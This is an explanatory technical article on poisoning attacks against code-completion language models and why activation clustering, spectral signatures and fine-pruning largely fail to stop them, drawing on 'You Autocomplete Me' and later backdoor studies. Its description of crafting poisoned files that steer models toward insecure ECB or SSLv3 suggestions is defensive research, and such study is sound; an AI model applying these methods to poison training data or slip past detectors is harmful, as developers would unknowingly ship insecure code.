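# The defenses tested in "You Autocomplete Me" against poisoned code completion, and their limits

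## The poisoning attack that the defenses had to stop

Code completion is an editor feature that suggests how to finish the line a programmer is typing. Traditional tools list every name that could legally come next. Newer tools add a code-completion model, a language model that ranks possible next pieces of code by their likelihood given the code typed so far. These models learn from thousands of public repositories (project folders), mostly on GitHub, and each repository's owner can put anything in it.

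Code completion models learn from public code, so strangers have some influence over what they suggest. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) used a few hundred to a few thousand crafted files to make two models recommend insecure code to developers who had no connection with the attacker. They then tested three existing defenses and judged them "largely ineffective".

Roei Schuster (Tel Aviv University and Cornell Tech), Congzheng Song (Cornell University), Eran Tromer (Tel Aviv University and Columbia University) and Vitaly Shmatikov (Cornell Tech) posted the paper in July 2020. They published it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2021, where USENIX lists it as a Distinguished Paper. Researchers still use the attack as a test case, and *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) includes it among eight representative attacks on code completion.

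### Bait and trigger

A developer who encrypts data with AES, a standard cipher, must also choose a mode, because AES works on short blocks and the mode determines how to handle a message many blocks long. In Python, the line might read `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)`. CBC mode uses an extra starting value, the `iv`, to randomize the result. The older ECB mode encrypts each block separately and without randomization, so equal blocks of plaintext become equal blocks of ciphertext, and anyone who sees the ciphertext can see the repetition. In its *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A* (2022), the US standards agency NIST calls the use of ECB for confidential information a severe security vulnerability.

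Schuster and colleagues took such a line from basicRAT, a small open-source program for controlling a computer remotely. Before the attack, their GPT-2-based model gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8%. After the attack, it gave ECB a rounded 100.0%. ECB is the *bait*, the insecure suggestion the attacker wants the model to make. The *trigger* is the place in the code where the developer has to pick a mode.

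This trigger is ordinary code that developers write when a program needs to encrypt something. The attacker never modifies the developer's code or the running model. In many later studies, the attacker instead adds a special pattern (an inserted trigger) to the model's input to make the model misbehave.

Two other baits work the same way. One is SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections. *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015), an internet standard, prohibits its use. `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` makes a good bait because it looks as legitimate as `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, the most common choice in Python code at the time, and differs from it by only one character. Despite its name, `PROTOCOL_SSLv23` refuses both SSLv2 and SSLv3. The other bait concerns password-based encryption, where a program turns a password into a key by hashing it many times. The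 usual advice is at least 1,000 iterations, and the bait is a much lower number, which lets an intruder guess passwords with less computation.

### What the attacker can do

Schuster and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. In data poisoning, the attacker can only plant crafted files in public code that someone else will train a model on. In model poisoning, the attacker gets hold of a trained model and trains it further on the crafted files. This requires control of part of the supply chain, such as the editor plugin that contains the model or the server that trains it. Model poisoning is harder to arrange, but it leaves little for a reviewer to find because it changes only the stored numbers that make up the model, and version-control systems typically keep no history of those.

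Neither attacker needs to know the model's exact architecture. They only need to know roughly what the model can suggest and whether it processes comments, and they can learn both by using the product.

The crafted files are mostly real code. For an attack on all users, the attacker picks 800 ordinary Python files and inserts into each, at a random spot, a real line that selects an encryption mode, changed to select ECB. The attacker adds lines that use the same encryption module for other purposes to another 800 files, so that the model doesn't suggest ECB every time the module comes up. The password bait doesn't need this extra batch, because it is a number rather than a named setting of a module. The files must parse as valid Python, but they don't have to work, because nobody will run them.

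A targeted attack is meant to work only on the files of one repository, developer or organization. The attacker looks for text that appears in most of the target's files and hardly anywhere else. For vj4, a platform for programming competitions, the names of two of its own modules were enough. For basicRAT, the identifying text was a standard text-encoding declaration, two line breaks and an empty comment in the first few lines, a combination found in about 0.1% of randomly sampled files. The attacker copies the identifying text into the 800 files that contain the bait, then adds 800 files that lack this text and use a secure option, such as CBC, instead. The model learns to suggest ECB when the identifying text is present and CBC otherwise.

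*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the 2020 attack for lacking stealth because it acts wherever a developer uses an encryption library. The criticism is fair for the untargeted version but less so for the targeted one, although some targeted attacks also affected other people's files, as the results below show.

Most attacks used between 800 and 2,400 crafted files. Targeted data poisoning of the GPT-2-based model used 6,000, half with the bait and half with the secure answer. The attacker also repeated the identifying text eleven times in each of these baited files.

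### Two small models

The training corpus came from a 2020 archive of GitHub. Schuster and colleagues took 3,400 of the most-starred Python repositories, used 2,800 for training and split the rest evenly between validation and testing. For convenience, they also built the attacker's crafted files from the 2,800 training repositories, though a real attacker could use other code.

The larger model uses the architecture of GPT-2, a transformer language model with a little over 100 million parameters. It processes code as plain text, including comments, and predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word).

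The other model is Pythia, which Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built at Microsoft and deployed in the IntelliCode extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. Pythia is an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. Its input is a program's syntax tree, which leaves out comments, and it predicts only attributes, the names that follow a dot, such as `MODE_CBC` in `AES.MODE_CBC`. Schuster and colleagues did not have Microsoft's model, so they rebuilt it from the published description. After a search over settings, they chose two layers of 8 hidden units each, where Svyatkovskiy and colleagues had used 100 per layer. The rebuilt model's last hidden state therefore encodes an input as a list of only eight numbers. The detectors in the next section work on that list.

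These are small models of 2019–2020. Each took 12 to 15 hours to train on a single consumer graphics card. Microsoft has since deactivated the IntelliCode extension and now refers users to its Copilot assistant, according to heise online's *VS Code deactivates IntelliCode in favor of the paid Copilot*. Much larger models can also be poisoned. Tran and colleagues poisoned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters by training them further on crafted code. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 planted documents compromised language models of 600 million and of 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. But the defenses' results on a network with eight hidden units per layer are weak evidence of how they would perform on a model thousands of times larger.

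### Four measures

Two of the measures apply to detectors, which search the training data for poisoned files. Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 clean files and 100 poisoned ones, and a detector flags 2,000 of the clean files and 90 of the poisoned ones. Its *recall*, the share of poisoned files it flags, is 90%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of clean files it flags, is 20%. A defender who deletes every flagged file loses a fifth of the clean files and still trains on ten poisoned ones. The two rates have to be read together, because a detector that flags every file has 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate.

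The other two evaluate a model. The *top-1 rate* is how often the bait is the model's first suggestion. If a test contains 200 places where a developer must pick an encryption mode, and the model suggests ECB first in 150 of them, the top-1 rate is 75%. *Top-5 accuracy* measures how useful the model is on ordinary code. If the developer's real choice is among the first five suggestions in 920 places out of 1,000, top-5 accuracy is 92%. Schuster and colleagues chose five because editors almost always show at least that many suggestions. A good repair lowers the top-1 rate to its level before the attack and leaves top-5 accuracy unchanged.

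### How strong the attacks were

To measure the untargeted attacks, Schuster and colleagues inserted a line containing the trigger into each of 1,500 files sampled from the test repositories and recorded what the model suggested there. For the targeted attacks, they did the same with files from the targeted repositories. The table gives the top-1 rate of the two baits that matter for the defense tests, before and after each attack.

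| Model and scope of attack | ECB, data poisoning | SSLv3, data poisoning | ECB, model poisoning | SSLv3, model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all files | 0.0% → 100.0% | 2.2% → 90.5% | 0.0% → 100.0% | 2.2% → 93.0% |
| GPT-2, targeted files | 0.0% → 49.5% | 3.3% → 46.3% | 0.0% → 73.6% | 3.4% → 69.6% |
| Pythia, all files | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 39.5% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 92.7% |
| Pythia, targeted files | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 96.7% | 0.0% → 27.3% | 0.0% → 58.2% |

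The top row is the most alarming, especially the data-poisoning half, because that attacker only added files to a public corpus. For the untargeted data-poisoning results, Schuster and colleagues put the crafted files for all three baits into one corpus and trained each model on it once. The same GPT-2-based model therefore recommended ECB every time and SSLv3 nine times in ten.

On GPT-2, targeted data poisoning was weaker and less precise than model poisoning. It made ECB the first suggestion in 49.5% of the target's files and 22.0% of unrelated files, compared with 73.6% and 0.3% for model poisoning. The targeted data-poisoning figures come from only three repositories per bait, so the oddly high 96.7% for SSLv3 on Pythia is weak evidence.

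On Pythia, the ECB attack had a real effect only under targeted model poisoning, which made ECB the first suggestion in 27.3% of cases. The rate was 0.1% under untargeted model poisoning and zero under data poisoning. The attacks also pushed ECB into Pythia's first five suggestions more often (from 72.8% to 91.8% under untargeted data poisoning), but this is weak evidence of danger, because AES has only a handful of modes and the clean GPT-2-based model already listed ECB in its first five every time. So in most of the Pythia tests with ECB, a defense had little to undo, and a low top-1 rate afterward is not evidence that it worked.

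Overall accuracy barely changed after poisoning, so it would not have alerted a defender. Data poisoning left the GPT-2-based model's top-5 accuracy at 92.6–92.9%, compared with 92.7% for the clean model, and Pythia's at 88.5–88.8%, compared with 88.5%. Model poisoning lowered accuracy slightly more, usually by less than one percentage point and at most by about two. The damage was visible in a narrower test on other attributes of the attacked modules, where data poisoning reduced the share of correct first suggestions from 41% to 29% for the SSL module and from 60% to 50% for AES. But a defender would have to suspect those modules already to think of running this test.

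Untargeted data poisoning also worked for the bait with too few password iterations, raising its top-1 rate on the GPT-2-based model from 0.6% to 77.4%. Pythia does not predict numbers, so it cannot learn this bait. Schuster and colleagues tested the defenses only on the ECB and SSLv3 baits, so they did not measure how well any of the three defenses works against a plain-number bait.

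## Activation clustering and spectral signatures: finding poisoned files from the model's internal representations

Both detectors that Schuster and colleagues tested look for poisoned files by their effect on a model, which may reveal files that a defender cannot spot by reading them. The defender trains a model on the suspect corpus, poison included, then runs the training inputs through it and records each input's representation. In these tests, the representation is the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its prediction. If training on the poison has given the model a special rule, the representations of inputs that follow the rule may be separated from the rest. The defender deletes the inputs that stand out and trains a new model on what remains.

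### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, designed activation clustering for classifiers, models that give each input one of a few labels. In one of their tests, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticker to the training data and labels them "speed limit". The trained model then labels both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with the sticker "speed limit", but for different reasons. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to show in the last hidden layer.

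For each label, the method collects the representations of all inputs with that label. Distances between very long lists of numbers are a poor guide to similarity, so the method shortens each representation to 10 numbers using independent component analysis, which re-expresses the data as signals that are as statistically independent as possible. K-means then splits the inputs into two groups by placing two centers, assigning each input to the nearer one, moving each center to the average of its group, and repeating until the groups settle.

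K-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues proposed three ways to do this without known examples of poison. The defender can suspect a group that is much smaller than the other, or check how cleanly the two groups separate. The most reliable way was to train a new model without one of the groups and see how it classifies the inputs left out. If it classifies most of the pictures labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, the group is poisoned.

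On handwritten digits, traffic signs and movie reviews, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean inputs almost perfectly. When a class had no poisoned inputs, its two clusters were usually similar in size, and the most uneven split was 70% to 30%.

### Spectral signatures

The second detector looks for a direction instead of two groups. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also worked with one label at a time. They computed the average representation, subtracted it from each input's representation, and found the direction *v* along which the results vary most (the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centered representation per row). Each input *x* with representation *R(x)* then gets a score:

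score(*x*) = ((*R(x)* − average) · *v*)²

Each input's score is its squared distance from the average, measured only along *v*. The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned inputs they expect, removes 1.5 times that many inputs, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the model from scratch.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label. The attacker added 250 or 500 mislabeled images with a small mark, such as one colored pixel. In most runs, the filter left fewer than ten poisoned images, and often none. In the worst run with the main network, it left 57. After retraining, the mark had almost no effect.

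Tran, Li and Mądry also proved a condition under which the method must work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the data, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance, in any direction, of both the clean and the poisoned representations. If the squared distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation is at least 6σ²/ε, a cutoff along *v* puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. To meet this condition, the averages have to be about 7.7σ apart with 10% poison and about 27σ apart with 0.8%. The method can succeed when the condition fails, but the formula shows that detection is harder when there is little poison or the clean data vary a lot.

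An example with invented numbers shows how it can go wrong. Suppose each file's representation has only two numbers. Five clean web server files sit at (3, 0), five clean numerical files sit at (−3, 0), and one poisoned file sits at (0, 1). The points vary most from left to right, so *v* is the horizontal direction, which separates the two kinds of clean code. Every clean file scores 9 and the poisoned file scores 0, so a filter would delete all the clean files before the poisoned one. The proof's condition requires a squared distance of 594 here, but the actual squared distance is 1. K-means, applied directly to these points, also splits them into left and right, which puts the poisoned file in a cluster with five clean ones.

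Both methods worked on images even when the clean inputs were varied. Tran, Li and Mądry merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets", Chen and colleagues merged three digits into one class, and both teams still found the poison. But in those attacks the poisoned images carried the wrong label, and the mark was the only feature that reliably predicted that label, so training gave the mark a strong influence on the representation. A poisoned code file has no wrong label and is mostly real code, with one line that a careless programmer might well have written. This may be why the detectors did worse on code, though Schuster and colleagues did not test that explanation.

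### The tests on code completion

Schuster and colleagues followed the published methods closely. For activation clustering, they reduced the last hidden states to 10 independent components, split them into two groups with K-means and classified one group as poisoned. The rebuilt Pythia's last hidden state has only eight numbers, so for that model there was nothing to reduce. For spectral signatures, they used the single top direction and flagged inputs whose score exceeded a threshold suggested by the 2018 paper. A code-completion model has no short list of labels, and they describe no step that sorts inputs by label. They put clean and poisoned inputs into one collection.

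Schuster and colleagues also assumed an "extremely strong defender" who already had baited files from the attacker's own set. A real defender would not have these files, and one who did could search the corpus for the bait. They wrote that both methods need such examples. The original version of activation clustering does not, so their test gave it more information than it was designed to need.

The table gives the published false positive rates (FPR) and recall.

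| Model and scope of attack | Bait | Clustering: FPR | Clustering: recall | Spectral: FPR | Spectral: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all files | ECB | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2, all files | SSLv3 | 45.0% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 43.0% |
| GPT-2, targeted | ECB | 41.2% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-2, targeted | SSLv3 | 42.9% | 73.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| Pythia, all files | ECB | 87.5% | 100.0% | 54.8% | 39.0% |
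| Pythia, all files | SSLv3 | 33.6% | 100.0% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Pythia, targeted | ECB | 54.9% | 100.0% | 50.1% | 42.3% |
| Pythia, targeted | SSLv3 | 44.5% | 99.7% | 17.8% | 100.0% |

Flagging inputs at random would give equal recall and false positive rates. In six of the eight rows, spectral signatures did no better than this, with a false positive rate higher than its recall (by only 0.2 percentage points in one row). It worked well only for SSLv3 on Pythia. Attack strength doesn't explain the difference, because the untargeted ECB attack on GPT-2 succeeded every time and the detector still failed to pick out the poisoned files.

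Activation clustering beat random flagging in every row, by between 5 and 66 percentage points. On Pythia it missed almost no poisoned files, and its main failing was false alarms. But two of the four Pythia rows concern ECB, and data poisoning never made ECB Pythia's first suggestion, so the poisoned files detected in those rows had done little harm.

On GPT-2, it also missed some of the poison. The untargeted attacks used 800 baited files for each bait, so recall of 86% for ECB and 75% for SSLv3 would leave 112 and 200 files. The targeted attacks used 3,000, of which 231 and 810 would remain. Schuster and colleagues did not retrain a model on the filtered data, so their tests don't show whether the remaining files would be enough for the attack to survive. In the study of near-constant poison numbers described earlier, only about 250 documents were enough, but for a different attack.

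### From the test to a whole corpus

If the rates in the table applied to a corpus of 100,000 clean files and 800 poisoned ones, spectral signatures, in its best row, would remove all 800 poisoned files and 17,800 clean ones. Having people review the flagged files instead would be slow, since only one in 23 would be poisoned. Activation clustering, in its best row, would remove all the poisoned files and 33,600 clean ones.

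When the false positive rate exceeds recall, filtering slightly increases the share of poisoned files in the corpus. At the rates for the untargeted SSLv3 attack on GPT-2, spectral signatures would delete 48,800 clean files and 344 poisoned ones, raising the poisoned share from 0.79% to 0.88%.

But the rates probably do not apply to a whole corpus. In the July 2020 preprint, Schuster and colleagues wrote that they measured how well the detectors separate the bait from all other attributes within the attacker's own files. That sentence is missing from the published paper. If the procedure stayed the same, a false positive in the table is a harmless piece of code in a file the attacker made, not a legitimate file written by someone else. The false-positive rate for whole files in a real corpus could be lower, because most of them look nothing like the attacker's files. It could also be higher,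 because a file contains many attributes and a strict filter would drop the whole file if even one were wrongly flagged.

The spectral threshold is another reason for doubt. Under the original rule, a defender who expects 800 poisoned files removes the 1,200 with the highest scores. This deletes at most 1,200 of the 100,000 clean files, or 1.2%, far below the 17.8–89.8% in the table. With a correct estimate of the amount of poison, the rule could produce the published figures only if more than a quarter of the inputs examined were poisoned. So either the test set contained a very high share of poisoned inputs or the threshold worked differently. Schuster and colleagues concluded that either defense would discard a substantial part of the legitimate corpus, but that does not follow for spectral signatures under the original rule. The filter's usefulness would depend on how many of the 800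 poisoned files were among the 1,200 it removed, and the six poor rows suggest that few would be.

The clustering figures also changed a great deal between versions. The preprint reported 0% recall in three of the four Pythia rows (untargeted SSLv3 and both targeted attacks), while the published paper reports 99.7–100%. With only two groups, zero recall means that K-means put every poisoned input into one group and the detector flagged the other. If the detector had flagged the group containing the poisoned inputs, recall in those rows would have been 100%, with false positive rates of 46%, 57% and 80%. A different choice of group could therefore explain much of the change.

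New models may also explain some of the change in the clustering results, because Schuster and colleagues strengthened the attacks between the preprint and the published paper. Untargeted data poisoning made the GPT-2-based model suggest ECB first in 16.2% of cases in the preprint and 100% in the published paper. Schuster and colleagues don't explain the new clustering results in the published section on defenses. The spectral figures for SSLv3 on Pythia barely changed between the two versions.

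### Later tests with retraining and with subtler poison

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) retrained the model on the filtered data and measured how often the attack still worked, a step missing from the earlier tests. Their models write one-sentence summaries of Python functions. The attack makes the model output a fixed false summary when a function contains a trigger the attacker has inserted, such as a piece of code that never runs. They tested three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a defense, the attack succeeded every time in all nine combinations.

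They tested 28 settings of spectral signatures in each scenario. The usual setting for code models scores inputs along the top ten directions instead of one, and removes 1.5 times the poisoned share. By their count, another setting did better in six of the nine scenarios. But in one of those six, both settings stopped the attack completely, and in another, switching settings lowered the attack's success rate only from 100% to 99%. The largest drop was from 100% to 4.3%, for randomly generated triggers at 5% poisoning.

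The number of directions matters most for the earlier result, because Schuster and colleagues used only one. At 1% poisoning, the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time on average with one to three directions, but 10.8% of the time with ten or more. The untargeted attacks on code completion also had a low poisoning rate, with 800 baited files making up about 0.3% of the corpus, based on 2,800 training repositories and the preprint's average of 89 files per repository. More directions might therefore have helped, and the published failure of spectral signatures is partly due to the configuration used.

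Le and colleagues picked the best settings after seeing which ones worked, but a defender knows neither the attack nor the poisoning rate. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, using more directions worked slightly worse on average. When they used 50 directions against 1% poisoning on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack still succeeded in 12.5%, 50% or 100% of cases, depending on the trigger. These results may also not carry over to the attack on code completion, which does not need to insert a trigger foreign to the surrounding code.

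Their results also show that recall can be a poor guide to whether an attack survives. Across all settings, the rank correlation between recall and the defense's success was only 0.31 (1 would be perfect agreement). It was about zero at 5% and 10% poisoning but 0.86 at 1%, so recall may be more informative for attacks as sparse as those on code completion. The share of the remaining data that is clean was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.76 overall. They define "false positive rate" as the share of flagged inputs that are clean, which differs from the definition in the table above. By their definition, the best spectral row in the 100,000-file example has a rate of 95.7%, not 17.8%, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

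Poison without an inserted trigger is closer to the original attack. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested both detectors against such poison on three models that turn a written description into Python code. The attacker leaves the description alone and replaces secure code with an insecure version that does the same job. The exact figures are uncertain because the training set had only 1,200 samples. Improta also used methods other than independent component analysis to shorten the representations.

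On entirely clean data, activation clustering falsely flagged 61% of the samples with one combination of model and clustering method, and 1% with another. Improta scored the detectors on poisoned data by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) and runs from 0 to 1. Both detectors did best when a fifth of the data was poisoned, far more than an attacker needs. Even then, the best F1 was 0.40 for activation clustering and 0.34 for spectral signatures, compared with 0.33 for flagging every sample.

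## Fine-pruning: repairing a poisoned model with clean code

Fine-pruning modifies the trained model without changing the training data. The defender doesn't have to find any poisoned files, so the method also applies to model poisoning, where the defender may never see them. But the defender needs some code that is known to be free of poison.

### How it works

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) is based on the observation that a neural network usually has more capacity than its task requires. In one test, a face recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. Some units in a late layer responded to the sunglasses but were inactive for ordinary faces. Removing those units should disable the attack with little effect on normal use.

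The defender runs clean inputs through the model and records each unit's average activation. They then remove units one at a time, starting with the least active, and stop when accuracy on clean data falls below a chosen limit. Finally, they briefly train the remaining network on clean data.

Liu and colleagues found that pruning goes through roughly three phases. The earliest removals have no effect, because those units do nothing for any input. Later removals weaken the attack, and after that accuracy on clean data starts to fall. In their tests, the attack collapsed once 68–82% of the units in the pruned layer had been removed. A defender sees only the drop in accuracy, because measuring the attack would require knowing the trigger.

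Retraining alone often fails because it changes only the units that are active on the training inputs. If the attack's units are idle on clean data, retraining on that data leaves their weights unchanged. Pruning alone also fails if the attacker controls training and prepares for it. The attacker removes the idle units, trains the rest of the network on poisoned data, and then puts the idle units back as decoys. The defender prunes the decoys, which leaves the attack in place. But the attack now uses units that are also active on normal inputs, so retraining on clean data can change them. The table gives the share of trigger inputs on which each attack succeeded.

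| Task and attack | No defense | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Faces, attack with decoys | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spoken digits, ordinary attack | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits, attack with decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, attack with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

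Fine-pruning reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in these tests. The tests all used convolutional networks whose idle units output exactly zero, and Liu and colleagues cautioned that the method might not work on other designs, such as LSTMs. GPT-2 and Pythia also have different designs, and their units can output negative numbers, so a low average activation does not necessarily mean that a unit is idle.

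The trigger also differs. Some ordinary code selects an encryption mode, though only about 2% of the training repositories select an AES mode, whereas ordinary photographs don't contain the attacker's sunglasses. Units that serve the ECB attack may therefore be somewhat active on clean code, which would make them harder to isolate by pruning. But retraining can include examples of the secure choice in the context the attack targets, so it may contribute more to the defense here than it did on images, though Schuster and colleagues did not report the effects of pruning and retraining separately.

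### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Schuster and colleagues removed the 80% of units with the smallest activations from the last hidden layer, then retrained the model on part of the held-out clean code. That layer has 768 units in a standard GPT-2 of this size, so about 154 would remain. They fixed the share in advance, whereas Liu and colleagues pruned until they reached an accuracy limit.

Fine-pruning removed almost all of the attacks' effect on GPT-2. In the files each attack targeted, the bait's top-1 rate fell from as high as 100% to 0–3.3% in every test, which is about the clean model's level (0% for ECB and 2.2–3.4% for SSLv3). The clean model also listed ECB among its first five suggestions, so finding it there after the repair doesn't mean the repair failed.

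In one targeted test, fine-pruning made SSLv3 the model's top suggestion more often in files outside the target, 3.9% of the time instead of 0.8%. The model was probably returning to its ordinary behavior, because the attacker had trained it to suggest the secure option in those files.

On Pythia, the SSLv3 attack partly survived fine-pruning. Its top-1 rate fell from 92.7% to 37.7% under untargeted model poisoning and from 96.7% to 33.3% under targeted data poisoning, still well above the clean model's rate of zero. Removing 80% of the eight units in Pythia's last hidden layer would leave one or two. A network this small may have no idle units, so the attack and normal predictions would have to share them. That could explain both the surviving attack and Pythia's larger loss of accuracy, but it is an inference that Schuster and colleagues did not test.

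The July 2020 preprint called fine-pruning "highly effective against model poisoning, but not always against data poisoning". The exception was the untargeted SSLv3 attack on GPT-2, which had failed in that version. The poisoned model suggested SSLv3 first in only 0.8% of cases before fine-pruning, but in 50.2% afterward. The published version of this attack was much stronger, yet fine-pruning removed it. The preprint result shows that fine-pruning can make an insecure suggestion more common, so a defender should test the repaired model on security-sensitive choices before releasing it.

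### Is the loss of accuracy too high?

Schuster and colleagues rejected fine-pruning mainly because it reduces the model's accuracy. They reported that top-5 accuracy fell by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia (the rounded entries in their table imply up to 2.5 and 7.1). They argued that even 2.3 points is a lot for a code-completion model, and about three times the average loss that model poisoning caused on GPT-2. They also considered the loss from fine-pruning unavoidable, whereas an attacker can avoid the loss from poisoning by retraining the model from scratch, though this weakens the attack somewhat.

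A loss of 2.3 points is noticeable, since it is more than half of GPT-2's 4.2-point lead over Pythia. But comparing it with the attacker's loss doesn't help a defender decide whether to fine-prune, because they have to weigh less useful suggestions against insecure ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers request a million completions from a poisoned GPT-2, and one in 10,000 involves choosing an encryption mode. Fine-pruning would prevent about 100 first suggestions of ECB, but the right answer would be missing from the first five suggestions in 23,000 more cases. If a developer loses three seconds each time, that adds up to about 19 hours, or 12 minutes for each ECB suggestion prevented. The trade is worthwhile if even a small share of those ECB suggestions would have ended up in released software. Insecure suggestions are also harder to catch, because developers may never notice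 them, while a missing suggestion is obvious right away.

A defender who does not know which models are poisoned may have to repair them all. If only one in 100 is poisoned, preventing each ECB suggestion then takes about 19 hours instead of 12 minutes. Fine-pruning is therefore much easier to justify for a model already under suspicion than as a routine step.

Later work on images suggests that fine-pruning itself causes part of the loss, but that more clean data can reduce it. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied defenses to unpoisoned image classifiers. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but by only 0.28 points with all of it. A defender with more clean code than Schuster and colleagues used might therefore lose less than 2.3 points. Schuster and colleagues did not state how much clean code they used or report the loss from fine-pruning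 an unpoisoned model.

Xu and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy after fine-pruning depended little on its accuracy before. Across four groups of unpoisoned models, starting accuracy differed by about three points, but accuracy after fine-pruning differed by less than one. Similarly, in the four untargeted tests in the preprint on code completion, GPT-2 started at 91.4–92.7% and always ended at about 88.9%. The drop in accuracy therefore depended mostly on the starting point, so it is a poor measure of how hard a particular attack was to remove.

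### The need for clean code

Fine-pruning assumes a clean dataset that is small enough to vet and still representative of the code the model has to complete, but these requirements conflict. If 2% of repositories select an AES mode, a sample of 100 repositories would contain about two that do, which gives the model few chances to relearn the secure choice. A larger sample would contain more but would take more work to vet, and public code is hard to certify as clean. Schuster and colleagues knew their held-out code was clean because they had made all the poison themselves.

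In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when this assumption fails. They used three attacks to make a code model with 350 million parameters suggest code that would let an outsider read files outside the permitted folder. The simplest attack put the insecure code directly into the training files, as the 2020 attack had done. The other two hid it in documentation text, and one of these also left out part of the code. An attack counted as successful on a test prompt if at least one of ten suggestions was insecure.

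The defense removed 4% of the units in the model's feed-forward layers, the point where accuracy first dropped noticeably. After ten rounds of retraining on 10,000 clean files, the simplest attack's success rate fell from 80% to 55%. The rates for the other two attacks fell from 77.5% to 52.5% and from 55% to 25%. Before poisoning, the model gave at least one insecure suggestion for 12.5% of the prompts, so the defense removed only about a third of the simplest attack's effect. Pruning 8% of the units gave similar results. On a standard set of programming problems, the share the model solved at least once in 50 attempts fell by 1.25 percentage points on average.

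Longer training of any kind seems to weaken these attacks, so even this modest benefit may not come from pruning or from the clean code. When Aghakhani and colleagues continued training on the poisoned data, the simplest attack's success rate fell to 45% by the tenth round.

They then put ten poisoned files among the 10,000 clean ones. After three rounds of retraining, the simplest attack's success rate was back at 80%, compared with 70% when the files were all clean. After ten rounds, the rates were 65% and 55%. The reported rates move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests there were only 40 test prompts, so a ten-point difference represents about four prompts. Still, after three rounds with the contaminated set, all three attacks succeeded as often as before the defense, or slightly more often.

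The contrast with GPT-2 is hard to interpret because the tests differed in so many ways. Schuster and colleagues pruned 80% of one layer, attacked the choice of a single name, and counted only the first suggestion. Aghakhani and colleagues pruned 4% of units across all layers, attacked a longer piece of code, and tested one type of vulnerability on one model.

### Tests on newer models

Recent studies have tested pruning and retraining mostly as separate defenses. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of choosing which attention heads (the parts that relate each token to others) to remove from a language model. One method worked best against triggers based on sentence structure and two others against triggers based on writing style, so the best choice depends on the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. *Security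 in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method that prunes a model once after training. On most of the models tested, it either failed to remove an inserted trigger's effect or seriously damaged the model, sometimes causing it to collapse completely.

Tran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on retraining with code. Their attack uses the formatting style of the developer's code as its trigger. They retrained poisoned versions of CodeQwen1.5, a 7-billion-parameter code model, on 8,000 secure scripts. They also tried BEEAR, a defense that searches for changes to the model's internal representations that cause bad behavior, then trains the model to behave well despite them. The table gives the share of trigger-style prompts for which the model wrote vulnerable code.

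| Vulnerability | No defense | Retraining | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 97.6% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| Access to files outside a folder | 85.8% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Operating-system command injection | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8% | 84.6% | 80.7% |
| SQL injection | 72.4% | 60.2% | 57.8% |

Neither defense came close to removing the attack. For command injection, retraining also increased the share of vulnerable code on prompts without the trigger style, from 22.3% to 41.6%. Tran and colleagues did not test pruning, so these results show only that retraining on secure code is not enough. Retraining may have fallen short because the secure scripts lacked the trigger style and so never contradicted the rule the model had learned. But retraining on secure code in several popular styles also weakened the attack only slightly.

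General language models give similar results. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), 17 poisoned models still had an average attack success rate of 99% after one round of retraining on clean data.

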